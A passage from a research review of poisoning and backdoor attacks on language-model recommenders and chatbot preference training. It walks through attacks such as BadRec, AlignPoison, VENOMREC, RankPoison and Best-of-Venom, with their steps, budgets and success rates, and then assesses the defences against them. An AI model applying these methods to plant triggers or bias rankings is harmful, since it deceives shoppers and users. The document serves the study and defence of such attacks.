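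The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs no separate reward model, because it calculates each item's score from the language model's own probabilities:

score = β × log(P(item) / P_ref(item))

P_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The scores then go into the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss for one record is

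loss = −log σ(score of chosen item − score of rejected item)

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the frozen copy gives the kettle and the lamp a probability of 0.2 each, and the current model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. If β is 1, the scores differ by 1.39, which means an 80% chance that a customer prefers the kettle. A record in which the kettle won adds 0.22 to the loss, and a reversed record adds 1.61. Chen and colleagues show that a record has more influence on training the more it contradicts the model's current scores, so a false record can have a strong effect.

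An attacker's options at this stage depend on where the rejected items come from. Chen and colleagues draw several at random for each chosen item. *DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using items that people skipped or never interacted with, and *Mult-DPO* (2026) also includes items that users rejected. The conversational recommender in *Shape Your Feed* (2026) uses explicit feedback from users, and language models supply the missing judgements. Its developers repeat the DPO stage regularly, which would give an attacker many chances to add false feedback.

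In any of these designs, a fake account can promote a target by choosing it. Demoting a rival is harder if the platform picks the rejected items at random. The Steam games dataset that Hu and colleagues used has 3,581 items, so with three randomly rejected items per record, a particular rival would appear among them in about one record in 1,200. If the platform instead treats skips or dislikes as rejections, a fake account can reject the rival whenever it appears. Chen and colleagues' method gives more weight to rejected items that the model currently scores highly, so false rejections of a popular product could be especially damaging.

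Some improvements to this stage could help an attacker. Hu and colleagues found that adding too many easily rejected items made recommendations worse, so their method focuses on cases where the model rates a rejected item above the chosen one. Those cases are informative in genuine data, but a fake account that picks an unwanted product over a popular one creates the same kind of record, and the method would probably prioritize it too.

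Data from honest users also contains false rejections, because a user may never have seen an item that the platform counts as rejected. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) reduces the damage by drawing rejected items at random from the model's top candidates, so that training is less likely to penalise the same item repeatedly. Random sampling is unlikely to stop a group of fake accounts that all target the same item.

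Nobody appears to have published an attack on the preference optimisation stage of a recommender. The closest experiments are on chatbots. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker acted as an ordinary user giving feedback. After DPO on 2,000 comparisons, 10% of them poisoned, the planted content appeared in 5% of the chatbot's open-ended answers. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that an attacker who used DPO scores to choose which comparisons to poison needed only a fraction of the poisoned data that random selection required. Recommenders that use DPO are probably vulnerable too, but how many false choices an attacker would need is unknown.

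### BadRec: a trigger made of words

Ning and colleagues' attack, BadRec, poisons the fine-tuning stage. It has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a trigger and adds it to the titles of several items.
2. The attacker creates fake users with random or copied histories, each of whom chooses one of those items next.
3. The platform fine-tunes its model on the real and fake users together.

The fake users share no taste that could explain their choices, so the model learns to choose the title with the trigger regardless of the user's history. A seller can then add the trigger to any product's title.

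The triggers were an unusual character, the word "Ethereal" and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". Ning and colleagues placed each at the end of the title or at a random position. They tested LLaRA on music, film and game data. For each test user, they added the trigger to a random item from the candidate list and checked whether the model recommended it. The ranges below cover all three triggers and both positions.

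| | Music (LastFM) | Films (MovieLens) | Games (Steam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model recommends the triggered item | 0.8–7.4% | 0–1.1% | 1.2–3.0% |
| Poisoned model recommends the triggered item | 98.4–100% | 95.7–100% | 99.4–99.7% |
| Clean model recommends the right item, no trigger | 47.5% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Poisoned model recommends the right item, no trigger | 46.7–52.1% | 43.2–47.4% | 42.9–47.4% |

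The clean model rarely chose the triggered items, so the triggers had little effect without poisoning. Ordinary accuracy rose in 17 of the 18 tests, but poisoning is unlikely to have improved the recommender. Ning and colleagues compared all six poisoned models for each dataset with the same clean result, so an unusually weak clean model could explain the pattern. The music and film percentages are also consistent with test sets of only about 122 and 95 users, where one user changes the result by about a percentage point. Whatever caused the rise, a platform that checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

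There may have been very few fake users. Hu and colleagues used a version of the music data with 1,220 sequences and held out a tenth for testing, which matches the apparent size of Ning and colleagues' test set. If both groups used the same version, there were about 976 real training examples, so a 1% budget was about ten fake users.

Ten may be enough because no honest customer has ever turned down an item with the trigger. In the earlier kettle example, an attacker had to outweigh 30 honest losses for "gooseneck spout", but an invented phrase has none. Language models are more complicated than that example's linear model, but the lack of honest losses probably helps explain why BadRec needs so little data. A common word such as "steel" should be harder to use because many honest customers have passed over steel products.

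Ning and colleagues trained TALLRec on 16 examples, one of which (6.25%) was poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger changed the model's answer from no to yes, and they report success rates close to 100% in most cases. This shows that a model can learn a trigger from a single example, but it doesn't show that one fake customer could control a real shop's recommendations, because a platform would normally have far more honest examples.

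### What BadRec assumes

Ning and colleagues imagine an insider, such as an engineer at an online shop, who plants a trigger and sells it to merchants. They also consider a company that pays an outside firm to train its model. Either the insider or the outside firm could put poisoned examples directly into the training data.

A seller might be able to do something similar by adding the trigger to their own product titles and buying the products through fake accounts. But the platform decides which accounts and purchases to train on, and may remove strange characters from titles. The experiment assumes that the fake examples make up a fixed share of the training data, so it doesn't show how many accounts a seller would need to reach that share.

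The test also puts the triggered item on the candidate list. A large shop can't fit a million titles into a prompt, so another system must first choose a shortlist. If that system shortlists the triggered kettle for 1% of shoppers, a 99% success rate means that about 1% of shoppers are recommended the kettle. The trigger would still be valuable, because it turns nearly every appearance on a shortlist into a recommendation. To reach more people, the seller would also have to influence the shortlist, perhaps with fake profiles.

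Keeping the trigger secret could be difficult because shoppers and competitors can read it. Other sellers might notice that "Ethereal" products were doing suspiciously well and copy the word. If several items on a shortlist had the trigger, only one could come first, but Ning and colleagues tested only one triggered item at a time. They also developed P-Scanner, which looks for suspicious text in titles.

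### AlignPoison: a trigger made of purchases

In the recommender that Zhang and colleagues attacked with AlignPoison, the language model receives item codes instead of titles. For Amazon products, a separate model first converts each item's text into an embedding and compresses it into a short code with, for example, three parts. The language model reads the codes of a user's past items and generates the next code one part at a time. The attacker can add fake histories and query the recommender but can't change any text, so the trigger has to be an item.

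Zhang and colleagues paired 20 of the most popular items with targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. On industrial products with a 1% budget, placing the popular item just before the target raised the target's rate of appearance in the top ten by 43.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points without the popular item.

This probably took few fake histories per target. The industrial data has 36,619 training interactions. If each counts as one history, the budget is about 370 fake histories, or roughly 18 for each pair of trigger and target. Eighteen repetitions of the same pair could be enough to put the target among the most common next purchases. The most popular trigger appears more than 2,300 times in the honest data, but the dataset has at least 3,000 products, so each product follows that trigger less than once on average.

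The full attack also chooses the items that come before the trigger. The attacker queries the clean recommender with many short histories and scores each one as

score = f(rank of the trigger)ᵃ × (exposure of the items in the history)ᵇ

Here f is higher when the recommender ranks the trigger closer to the top after that history. Exposure measures how often the history's items appear in the recommender's answers, and the attacker uses it as a stand-in for their popularity. The constants a and b set the importance of each part. Multiplying the parts favours histories that many real users might have and that naturally lead to the trigger. The attacker then samples histories with probability proportional to exp(score/α), so a smaller α concentrates more of the budget on the highest-scoring histories.

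The table shows how many percentage points each kind of fake history added to the target's appearances in the top ten. Every fake history ends with the trigger followed by the target.

| Items before the trigger | Industrial, 0.5% budget | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | Short videos, 0.5% | Short videos, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
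| Popular | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Chosen by AlignPoison | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

On short videos, choosing the histories at least doubled the effect. On industrial products, it helped most with the smaller budget, while on office products at 1% it made almost no difference. Most of the attack's effect on shopping data therefore comes from putting the trigger before the target, which requires no queries.

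Popular items usually did worse than random ones. Random histories may work well because they vary so much that the trigger is the only reliable clue to what comes next. On office products with the smaller budget, choosing histories by exposure alone added 4.8 points to the target's appearances in the top three, while random histories added 10.0. Choosing by the trigger's rank alone added 11.2 points, and using both signals added 16.6. Doubling the budget sometimes weakened an attack, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

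In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal clamp. The test user's history contained cutting oil, an angle gauge and the caliper. The clamp wasn't among the clean model's 50 suggestions, but it ranked first after an attack with a 0.5% budget. The seller didn't have to change anything about the clamp or know who this user was. But if the caliper were the latest item for only 1% of shoppers, a gain of 43.3 percentage points within that group would mean the target was shown to about 0.4% of all shoppers.

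Zhang and colleagues trained the recommender in two stages, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and the backdoor was present after both. They don't report how each stage affected it, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened the attack.

Conventional recommenders that don't read any text are also vulnerable to attacks that link two items in fake histories. *IndirectAD*, the earlier attack that uses a second item as a bridge, had a noticeable effect with fake users equal to only 0.05% of a platform's user base.

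### VENOMREC: changing words and pictures together

Some recommenders also use product photographs. A misleading description may then have less effect, because the unchanged photograph still shows what the product is. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to overcome this by changing both the description and the photograph. Its main target was VIP5, a recommender built on a small language model that receives text and image features for each item.

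The attacker controls 0.1% of users, or about 39 of the 39,387 in the clothing dataset, and can alter their histories and the text and images they contribute. The attacker doesn't have access to the recommender's parameters but knows which public text and image models it uses, and builds a stand-in from them. The attack has four steps:

1. Find best-selling items in the target's category and average their combined text and image embeddings. This average is the destination for the target's own embedding.
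2. Use the stand-in to find the words and parts of the image that most affect how it combines the two.
3. Alternate between small changes to the image and word replacements, keeping those that bring the target closer to the destination. Reject word changes that make the text and image noticeably less consistent.
4. Add the altered target to the controlled users' histories and wait for the platform to train on them.

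Guan and colleagues chose targets from the least popular fifth of items. They measured the share of test users who had the target in their top 5 or top 20. On clothing, they added the parts of the attack one at a time:

| What the attacker changes | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Histories only | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Histories and images | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Histories, images and text, without coordination | 7.2% | 56.2% |
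| Histories, with coordinated images and text | 11.6% | 71.7% |

The full attack also put the target in the top 20 for 58.4% of users on sports products and 86.7% on toys. A second test setting gave similar results. The coordinated changes helped considerably, but histories alone produced more than a third of the clothing result.

Existing attacks that changed only text reached 1.1% to 5.7% of clothing users, and those that changed only images reached 8.7% and 12.5%. These attacks lacked VENOMREC's histories linking the target to best-sellers, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of changing text and images together. The table is a fairer guide, although it omits the combination of histories and text edits without image changes. Uncoordinated text edits added 14.4 points to the top-20 figure after the attacker had altered the images, but they might have a different effect without the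 image changes.

The exposure figures are probably too high for a full catalogue. The clean model put the right product in its top 20 for 34% of users, which would be remarkable if it had ranked all 23,033 clothing items. It more likely ranked a much shorter list, on which the target had fewer competitors. The image changes may also be easier to make in the experiment than in practice. The method adjusts the numbers that an image model extracts from a photograph, but a seller would have to produce a photograph that yields them.

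### What does reading text add?

A trigger made of words gives the attacker more control than one made of purchases. In AlignPoison, the attacker has to choose the target before the platform trains its model, and the attack takes effect only when a shopper's latest item is the trigger. With BadRec, a seller could choose the product months after training, even one that didn't exist at the time. They could add the trigger before a busy shopping period and remove it afterwards. Investigators looking for fake purchases of the promoted product might find none, because the fake users had chosen other items.

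An attacker can also invent a phrase that no honest customer has encountered, so no honest data contradicts the fake examples that use it. AlignPoison, by contrast, has to use an item that many people already view or buy, so its fake histories compete with real records of what those people chose next.

Removing text from the recommendation step would solve only part of the problem. A platform that replaced titles with item codes would stop its language model from responding directly to "Ethereal", but fake histories could still teach the model to recommend a particular item after another appears in a user's history. Many systems also compute the codes from product text, so a seller might be able to manipulate them by writing a description that produces a code close to a best-seller's. Zhang and colleagues kept the text and codes fixed, so they didn't test this.

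An attacker who can change both text and histories seems to have the greatest advantage. Zhao and colleagues combined two existing text attacks with different kinds of fake histories. Both attacks worked best on all three datasets when the histories came from a stand-in recommender rather than from random or popular items. VENOMREC's results also suggest that text edits and fake histories reinforce each other.

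None of these experiments isolates the effect of reading text. BadRec and AlignPoison used different recommenders, and BadRec measured whether the model picked an item already on its shortlist, while AlignPoison measured whether a target reached the top ten. A direct test would train two versions of the same recommender, one with item titles and one with item codes, and attack each with the same number of fake users.

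## Which defences work, and how well?

The best defences in published tests weaken some attacks considerably, but none works in every case. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 survey covers 46 papers on defence, divide the defences into filters that clean the data before training and training methods that tolerate bad data. A platform can also act earlier, by controlling who supplies the data, or later, by checking what the finished model recommends.

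### Controlling who supplies the data

Fake accounts cost money, especially if a shop accepts reviews only from people who have bought the product. A check that blocks nine in ten fake accounts makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker can open ten times as many. The check would have to be strict, because *IndirectAD* had a noticeable effect with only 0.05% fake users, which would be 500 accounts on a site with a million users.

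For pairwise comparisons, Wu and colleagues recommend collecting answers from many people who each judge a small share of the pairs. They also suggest asking several people about the same pair and keeping the majority's answer. Suppose 5% of answers are false and scattered at random. A vote of three gives the wrong result only if at least two answers are false, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

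With five answers per pair, it falls to about 0.1%.

An attacker who can choose which pairs to answer falsely avoids most of this protection. In the Amazon experiment, flipping 225 of 4,500 labels was enough to move the lowest-scored comment to the top. With three answers per pair, the platform would hold 13,500 answers, and the attacker would need two false ones for each of the 225 pairs. The number of false answers would double to 450, but their share of all answers would fall from 5% to 3.3%.

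The platform can prevent this by assigning pairs to people at random. Someone who controlled 5% of the people would then hold a majority on only about 33 of the 4,500 pairs, and couldn't choose which ones.

Reviews don't fit this scheme because customers choose what to buy and review, and each review comes with one rating from one person. A shop could pay a panel to judge the same comments again, but it would learn the panel's tastes instead of its customers'. Voting also removes differences that a personalised recommender needs. If two people want a fast kettle and one wants a quiet kettle, the majority label omits the third person's preference.

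### Why is a false preference hard to recognise?

Checking the answers by hand helps little, because a planted preference can look the same as a sincere one. For example, someone who chooses a slow, quiet kettle over a fast, loud one may work for the manufacturer, or may have a baby asleep in the next room.

False labels are slightly easier to detect in the Amazon data, because the comments often make the star rating obvious. Suppose a platform had the linear model trained on honest data, which was right on 91.5% of new pairs, and flagged every record that disagreed with it. If an attacker had flipped 5% of the 4,500 labels at random, the platform would flag about 206 of the 225 false records, along with 363 honest ones. If the attacker had flipped 1%, it would flag 41 false records and 379 honest ones, so nine in ten of the flagged records would be genuine. The platform would also need trustworthy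 data to train the model.

### Removing suspicious comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested four defences that other researchers had developed mainly for classifiers. Three of them delete suspicious records and train on the rest.

**Spectral outlier removal** looks for records that stand out from the rest in the same way. For the Amazon data, Wu and colleagues joined the embeddings of the winning and losing comments into one list of numbers per record. The method finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the records furthest out along it. This can work well when poisoned records share an unusual feature, such as the same small sticker added to many photographs. Flipping a label, however, only swaps the two halves of the list. Comments probably vary more in which product they discuss than in anything a swap would change, so the method may end up removing comments about unusual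 products.

**Meta-Sift** assumes that a model trained on clean records will predict poisoned ones badly, so it looks for a subset of the data that yields a model with poor predictions on the rest. Such a model could also predict records from honest people with unusual tastes badly. The search requires repeated training, which Wu and colleagues considered impractical for their chatbot reward model.

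**High-loss removal** trains a model once, deletes the records that it predicts worst, and trains again. Wu and colleagues deleted 1.5 times as many records as the attacker had flipped, although a real platform wouldn't know how many were flipped. If the attacker flips 10% of the 4,500 records, this defence deletes 675, including at least 225 that the attacker didn't flip.

The method can also delete honest records and keep the poisoned ones. In the earlier kettle example, the attacker flipped 26 comparisons, after which "gooseneck spout" won 36 times out of 40. The trained model therefore gives the phrase a 90% chance of winning. The flipped records agree with this prediction, so each adds only 0.11 to the loss. The four remaining honest defeats add 2.30 each, and so do the 200 honest wins for texts that say "it leaks". A filter that deleted the 39 records with the highest loss (1.5 times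 26) would delete only honest ones.

Neither spectral nor high-loss removal was particularly effective on the Amazon data or in most of the robot tasks. In the video games, high-loss removal usually did about as well as the best defence, but no defence helped much once the attacker had flipped 10% of the labels.

### Finding fake users

A fake account's full history gives a detector more evidence than a single label does. But a detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) tested defences against attacks that promoted items with no exposure. Two detectors, GraphRfi and LLM4Dec, worked well against fake users with randomly chosen items, the kind of attack they had been trained to recognise. GraphRfi did much worse against other attacks. Methods meant to remove noise from the interaction data sometimes made an attack more successful, perhaps because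 they also removed honest records that would have outweighed the false ones.

Language models may help defend against these attacks, because their general knowledge doesn't depend on labelled examples of fraud. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. They also describe RewriteDetection, which splits an item's text in two and uses a language model to judge whether someone has maliciously rewritten it. The survey describes how these methods work but doesn't give their error rates.

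Zhang and colleagues measured error rates for two detectors on the invented histories from AlignPoison. The first, Fraudulent Action Propagation, starts from a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion to others through the items they have in common. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging users at random would have caught. The choice of starting suspects may have hurt its results. The researchers picked five users by how active they were and how rare their items were, whereas a real platform could start from accounts it had already caught.

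The second detector compares the numbers that the recommender computes internally for each history. Given one genuine history and one carefully chosen fake, it rated the fake as more suspicious 64% to 71% of the time (guessing would score 50%). It scored 88% to 94% against bandwagon histories, which are full of popular items. Choosing the histories carefully therefore made the attack much harder to detect.

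However, Zhang and colleagues removed the target, the final item in each fake history, before giving the history to this detector, and the target is the part that should look strangest. In the short-video data, each target had only one to five genuine appearances. At a 1% budget, the attack would add roughly 19 more, all immediately after the same popular video. A platform that counted sudden pairings like this might catch what both detectors missed, at least until attackers spread their fake histories over more time or more triggers.

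Attackers can also design fake profiles to evade detectors. The RAGAN system described earlier tests its profiles on its own detector and favours those that go undetected. A detector's results against fixed attacks therefore probably overstate how well it would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Limiting how much a false record can do

ALIBI, the fourth defence that Wu and colleagues tested, keeps every record but reduces the influence of each label. It adds random noise to the labels, estimates each original label by combining the noisy value with the model's current prediction, and trains the model on these estimates.

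A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose each label is 0 or 1 and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose width is b. Whatever noisy value comes out, it can change the odds of a label by a factor of at most

exp(1/b)

If b is 1, this factor is about 2.7. Suppose the model gives a leaking kettle a 10% chance of winning a comparison, which is odds of 1 to 9. A record of a win for that kettle can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 9, or 23%. Training then treats the record as a 23% chance of a win instead of a certain one. The same limit applies when the record comes from an honest customer who preferred that kettle.

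ALIBI draws on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's record has little effect on the result. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker changes more records, because each change multiplies the limit on the effect. For 45 flipped labels, the limit is 2.7^45, which is too high to offer any real protection. ALIBI's correction also relies on the model's predictions, which the false labels influence. Only experiments can show how much ALIBI helps against a coordinated attack.

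On the Amazon data, ALIBI helped more than any other defence. At a 10% budget, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. At these average rates, a promoted comment would stay far from the first page. But a comment that an unpoisoned model ranked first would still score below about 40% of the others after a demotion attack, so ALIBI wouldn't return it to the first page.

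ALIBI also helped considerably in two of the three robot tasks. For the chatbot reward model, it made no difference even when the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels, and neither spectral nor high-loss removal had a significant effect. ALIBI may have failed there because the dataset contains many identical responses. Flipping several comparisons that involve the same response could also shift the predictions ALIBI relies on. Wu and colleagues ran the chatbot test only once. All these tests used the attacks that worked best on undefended models, so an attacker who planned for ALIBI might do better.

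*Improving the Shortest Plank* proposes adversarial training instead. This method repeatedly nudges the model's learned numbers during training in the direction that most damages its predictions, so the model learns to predict well despite the nudges. Nobody has to identify the fake users. But the nudges have to be small, or the model would learn nothing, so the method may offer less protection against a strong planted link such as BadRec's.

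### A guarantee against unknown attacks

A new attack could defeat any of these defences. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out to prove that a limited number of fake users can't change a recommendation list by more than a certain amount, whatever ratings they give.

PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. A fake user can affect only the recommenders whose group includes that user. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and trains 10,000 recommenders on 100 customers each. One customer, Dana, belongs to about 1,000 of these groups, so Dana's recommendation depends on about 1,000 votes. A single fake account is in about 100 of those groups. If a kettle gets 400 votes and the runner-up gets 150, the fake account can at worst move 100 votes from the kettle to the runner-up, and the kettle still wins by 300 to 250.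 Two fake accounts could affect nearly 200 votes, enough to reverse the result.

The real calculation considers whole lists and allows for chance in the sampling. It gives each user a number r, meaning that at least r of the recommended items will stay on the list if there are at most e fake users. By default, Jia and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance that any user's number is wrong.

In Jia and colleagues' tests on film ratings, voting reduced accuracy little or not at all. With one standard algorithm, the share of the top ten recommendations that users liked went from 33.1% to 33.3% on a small dataset and from 27.0% to 26.3% on a larger one. With another algorithm, it rose on both. The main drawback is the amount of computing needed, since the method uses 100,000 recommenders by default. For a dataset of ten million ratings, they reduced this to 1,000.

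The guarantee has limits that matter for product promotion:

- **It protects most of a list, and an attacker needs only one place.** Jia and colleagues designed PORE against attacks that make recommendations worse in general. Even if nine of ten items are certain to stay, the attacker's kettle can take the tenth place on everyone's list.
- **It weakens quickly.** The small dataset has 943 users, and each recommender trains on 200. Ten fake users, about 1% of the total, would leave only about 9% of the groups without a fake. Smaller groups tolerate more fake users but give a weaker guarantee when there are few.
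- **It needs clean data.** The calculation of r starts from ratings that no attacker has touched, which a live shop can't be sure it has.
- **It covers new users with invented ratings, and nothing else.** The proof works for any algorithm, so a platform could in theory apply it to recommenders that read reviews. But if a seller rewrites a product description, every recommender that reads the description will be affected, and voting won't help. Training thousands of language models would also be far too expensive.

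### Checking titles and recommendations

Checking a trained model's ordinary accuracy is no more likely to expose AlignPoison than BadRec. For users whose latest item wasn't a trigger, the recommender for industrial products put the right item in its top ten 8% of the time before the attack and 9% to 10% afterwards. For office products, the figure was 13% before and 12% to 15% afterwards.

The alternative is to look for the trigger. P-Scanner, which Ning and colleagues developed to defend against BadRec, is a language model that checks each item's title for tampering. The platform then removes suspicious items from the candidate list before passing it to the recommender, which remains poisoned.

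Ning and colleagues trained the scanner on Netflix film titles into which they had inserted artificial triggers. A second language model rewrote the triggers to be more natural and learned to produce more of the kind the scanner missed. The scanner then trained on these harder examples, and the cycle repeated. The table compares P-Scanner with three of the seven other defences they tested. It shows how often the recommender still chose the item with the trigger, and how each defence changed the poisoned model's accuracy when there was no trigger.

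| Defence | What it does | Odd character | "Ethereal" | Sentence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.7–100% | 98.4–100% | 97.8–100% | |
| P-Scanner | Removes items with suspicious titles | 0–0.1% | 14.7–51.7% | 0–8.5% | −9.4 to +2.5 points |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites every title | 2.3–10.4% | 42.9–85.9% | 13.5–56.4% | −28.5 to −7.5 points |
| STRIP | Alters the user's history and checks whether the recommendations change | 45.9–85.1% | 55.7–82.1% | 37.2–81.9% | −6.3 to +2.9 points |
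| ONION | Removes items whose titles read more naturally without some word | 64.2–97.9% | 69.6–93.7% | 37.5–76.3% | −15.0 to −1.1 points |

P-Scanner almost eliminated the attack when the trigger was a strange character, and did nearly as well when it was a stray sentence. It was much less reliable when the trigger was "Ethereal", a word that could belong in the title of an album or a game. In the worst case, the recommender still chose the marked item about half the time. Like a flipped preference, a plausible word in a title is hard to identify as an attack, because an honest seller could have written it.

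Training the scanner on harder triggers made it much more effective. When "Ethereal" came at the end of a title, attacks succeeded 75% to 84% of the time against a scanner trained only on random triggers, compared with 25% to 52% against the full version. T5, a general-purpose language model, flagged so many clean titles when used without special training that the recommender's accuracy fell to between 7% and 24% in the tests with words and sentences. T5 is several years old, though, and a current model might do much better.

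Two other defences barely helped. One added a warning about tampering to the recommender's prompt, and the other used a language model to check whether each recommendation was reasonable. The attack's success rate was still above 94% against each.

These tests used three fixed triggers. An attacker who could test words on the scanner, or on a copy of it, would choose one it usually accepted. P-Scanner would also do nothing against AlignPoison, whose trigger is a real product with an ordinary title.

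### What do honest users lose?

Adding noise to labels makes every honest label less informative. The effect is easiest to calculate for a scheme simpler than ALIBI, in which the platform reverses each label with a probability of 25%. It can correct for this on average, because it knows the probability. But to estimate an evenly divided preference as precisely as before, it needs

1 / (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 4

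times as many labels. A best-seller with thousands of reviews could afford this. A new kettle with three reviews couldn't, and new products are also the ones that most need protection from attackers.

Filters also flag some genuine users, who can far outnumber the fakes caught when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On a site with a million genuine users and 500 fake accounts, it would flag 450 fakes and 10,000 real people, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Giving flagged users less weight, as LoRec does, harms genuine users less than deleting their data, but it leaves the fake accounts with some influence.

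Filters probably flag real people with unusual tastes more often than other real people. Detectors look for unusual behaviour, and the one Zhang and colleagues tested chose its first suspects partly because they liked rare items. Someone who reviews only gooseneck kettles might look a lot like a fake account. If the platform discards that person's reviews, its recommendations get worse for everyone else who likes gooseneck kettles. Its measured accuracy might even rise, because the customers left in the data are easier to predict.

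## How does the threat differ from poisoning the training of a chatbot?

Many chatbots learn from comparisons between pieces of text, using the same kind of Bradley–Terry reward model that Wu and colleagues fitted to Amazon reviews. False preferences can distort the reward model in either case. But a shop accepts reviews from almost anyone, while a chatbot developer often pays a small group of people to compare replies. Chatbot training also has an extra step between the reward model's scores and the text users see.

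### How preferences become answers

RLHF usually begins with a language model that the developer has already fine-tuned on example answers. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A model trained only to raise its score can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training tries to maximise

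average score − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached this goal exactly, the chatbot would give each reply with a probability proportional to

P_ref(reply) × exp(score / β)

where P_ref is the starting model's probability. Suppose the starting model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 tries, and every other reply scores 0. A poisoned reward model that gave this reply a score of 6.9β would make the chatbot use it half the time. A reply that started at one in a million would need 13.8β. In practice, rare replies are harder to promote than this suggests, because the reward model can score only what the language model writes during training. A shop's recommender doesn't have this problem, since the target product is already in the catalogue.

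Rearranging this formula gives the score that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses, β × log(P / P_ref), plus a constant that cancels out in any comparison between replies to the same prompt. Because DPO has no separate reward model, a false label directly affects the chatbot.

### What can false labels achieve on their own?

Annotators, the people paid to compare replies, usually choose between two finished replies and can't edit either. Kusaka and colleagues consider an annotator who gives false labels to be arguably the most realistic attacker.

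Wu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a dataset of 30,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for harmlessness. They built the reward model on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, helped by the many repeated answers in the data. They used only rank-by-distance because the gradient method needed too much computation for such a large model.

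They then trained a chatbot with poisoned reward models and measured how often it chose the attacker's reply. It did so less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%.

The attack's success rates of 100% on the reward model and 93% on the chatbot are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that reinforcement learning weakened it. In the reward-model test, the target was the answer that an honestly trained model scored lowest, which is the hardest to promote. In the chatbot test, it was a randomly chosen answer, which would usually be easier. The measures also differ, since a reply can outscore its alternatives without becoming the one the chatbot gives. A fair comparison would use the same targets in both stages, over more than one run.

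False labels can also change a chatbot's general habits. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which would cost more for customers who pay by the token. Their attack, RankPoison, has three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the shorter reply won.
2. Keep those where an honestly trained reward model gives the two replies similar scores.
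3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

When RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Flipping the same number of labels, chosen at random from the comparisons found in the first step, raised the average to 74. The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts with RankPoison and 57% with random flips. RankPoison also raised the share of harmful answers less, from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flips, so a developer checking for harmful answers would have less reason to suspect an attack.

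In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped only comparisons whose question contained the word "How". The poisoned chatbot then wrote longer answers than the clean chatbot to 70% of questions beginning with "How" and 54% of other prompts. This backdoor is weak, but people often type its trigger word.

Kusaka and colleagues started from RankPoison and looked for ways to produce the same effect with fewer flipped labels. On a safety dataset with 73,907 comparisons, their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips. The three chatbots they trained still wrote answers 29% to 40% longer than clean versions did, compared with 25% to 44% longer for the original attack. They trained these chatbots with DPO, so label flipping can work without a separate reward model.

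### What changes when the attacker writes the replies?

Comparisons are expensive to collect, so many developers use public datasets. A contributor to one of these datasets may be able to write new replies as well as choose which reply is marked as better.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted preference records to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. They had a language model rewrite good replies to mention the target in the desired way, then added records in which the rewritten replies won and others in which replies with the opposite opinion lost. The planted records equalled 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of a smaller one. On the smaller dataset, the poisoned reward models scored a planted reply above the genuinely preferred one 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean reward model.

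To train the chatbot, the researchers generated 32 replies to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeated this for three rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers by the end. 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On the smaller dataset, the chatbot ended up praising Coca-Cola in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers, but the attack meant to make it criticise the company reached only 11%.

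The planted replies had also gone into the example answers for the first fine-tuning, which gave the chatbot a head start. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already made the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its replies. The sampling helps explain why. At 5.3%, the chance that at least one of 32 replies contains the mention is

1 − 0.947³² ≈ 82%

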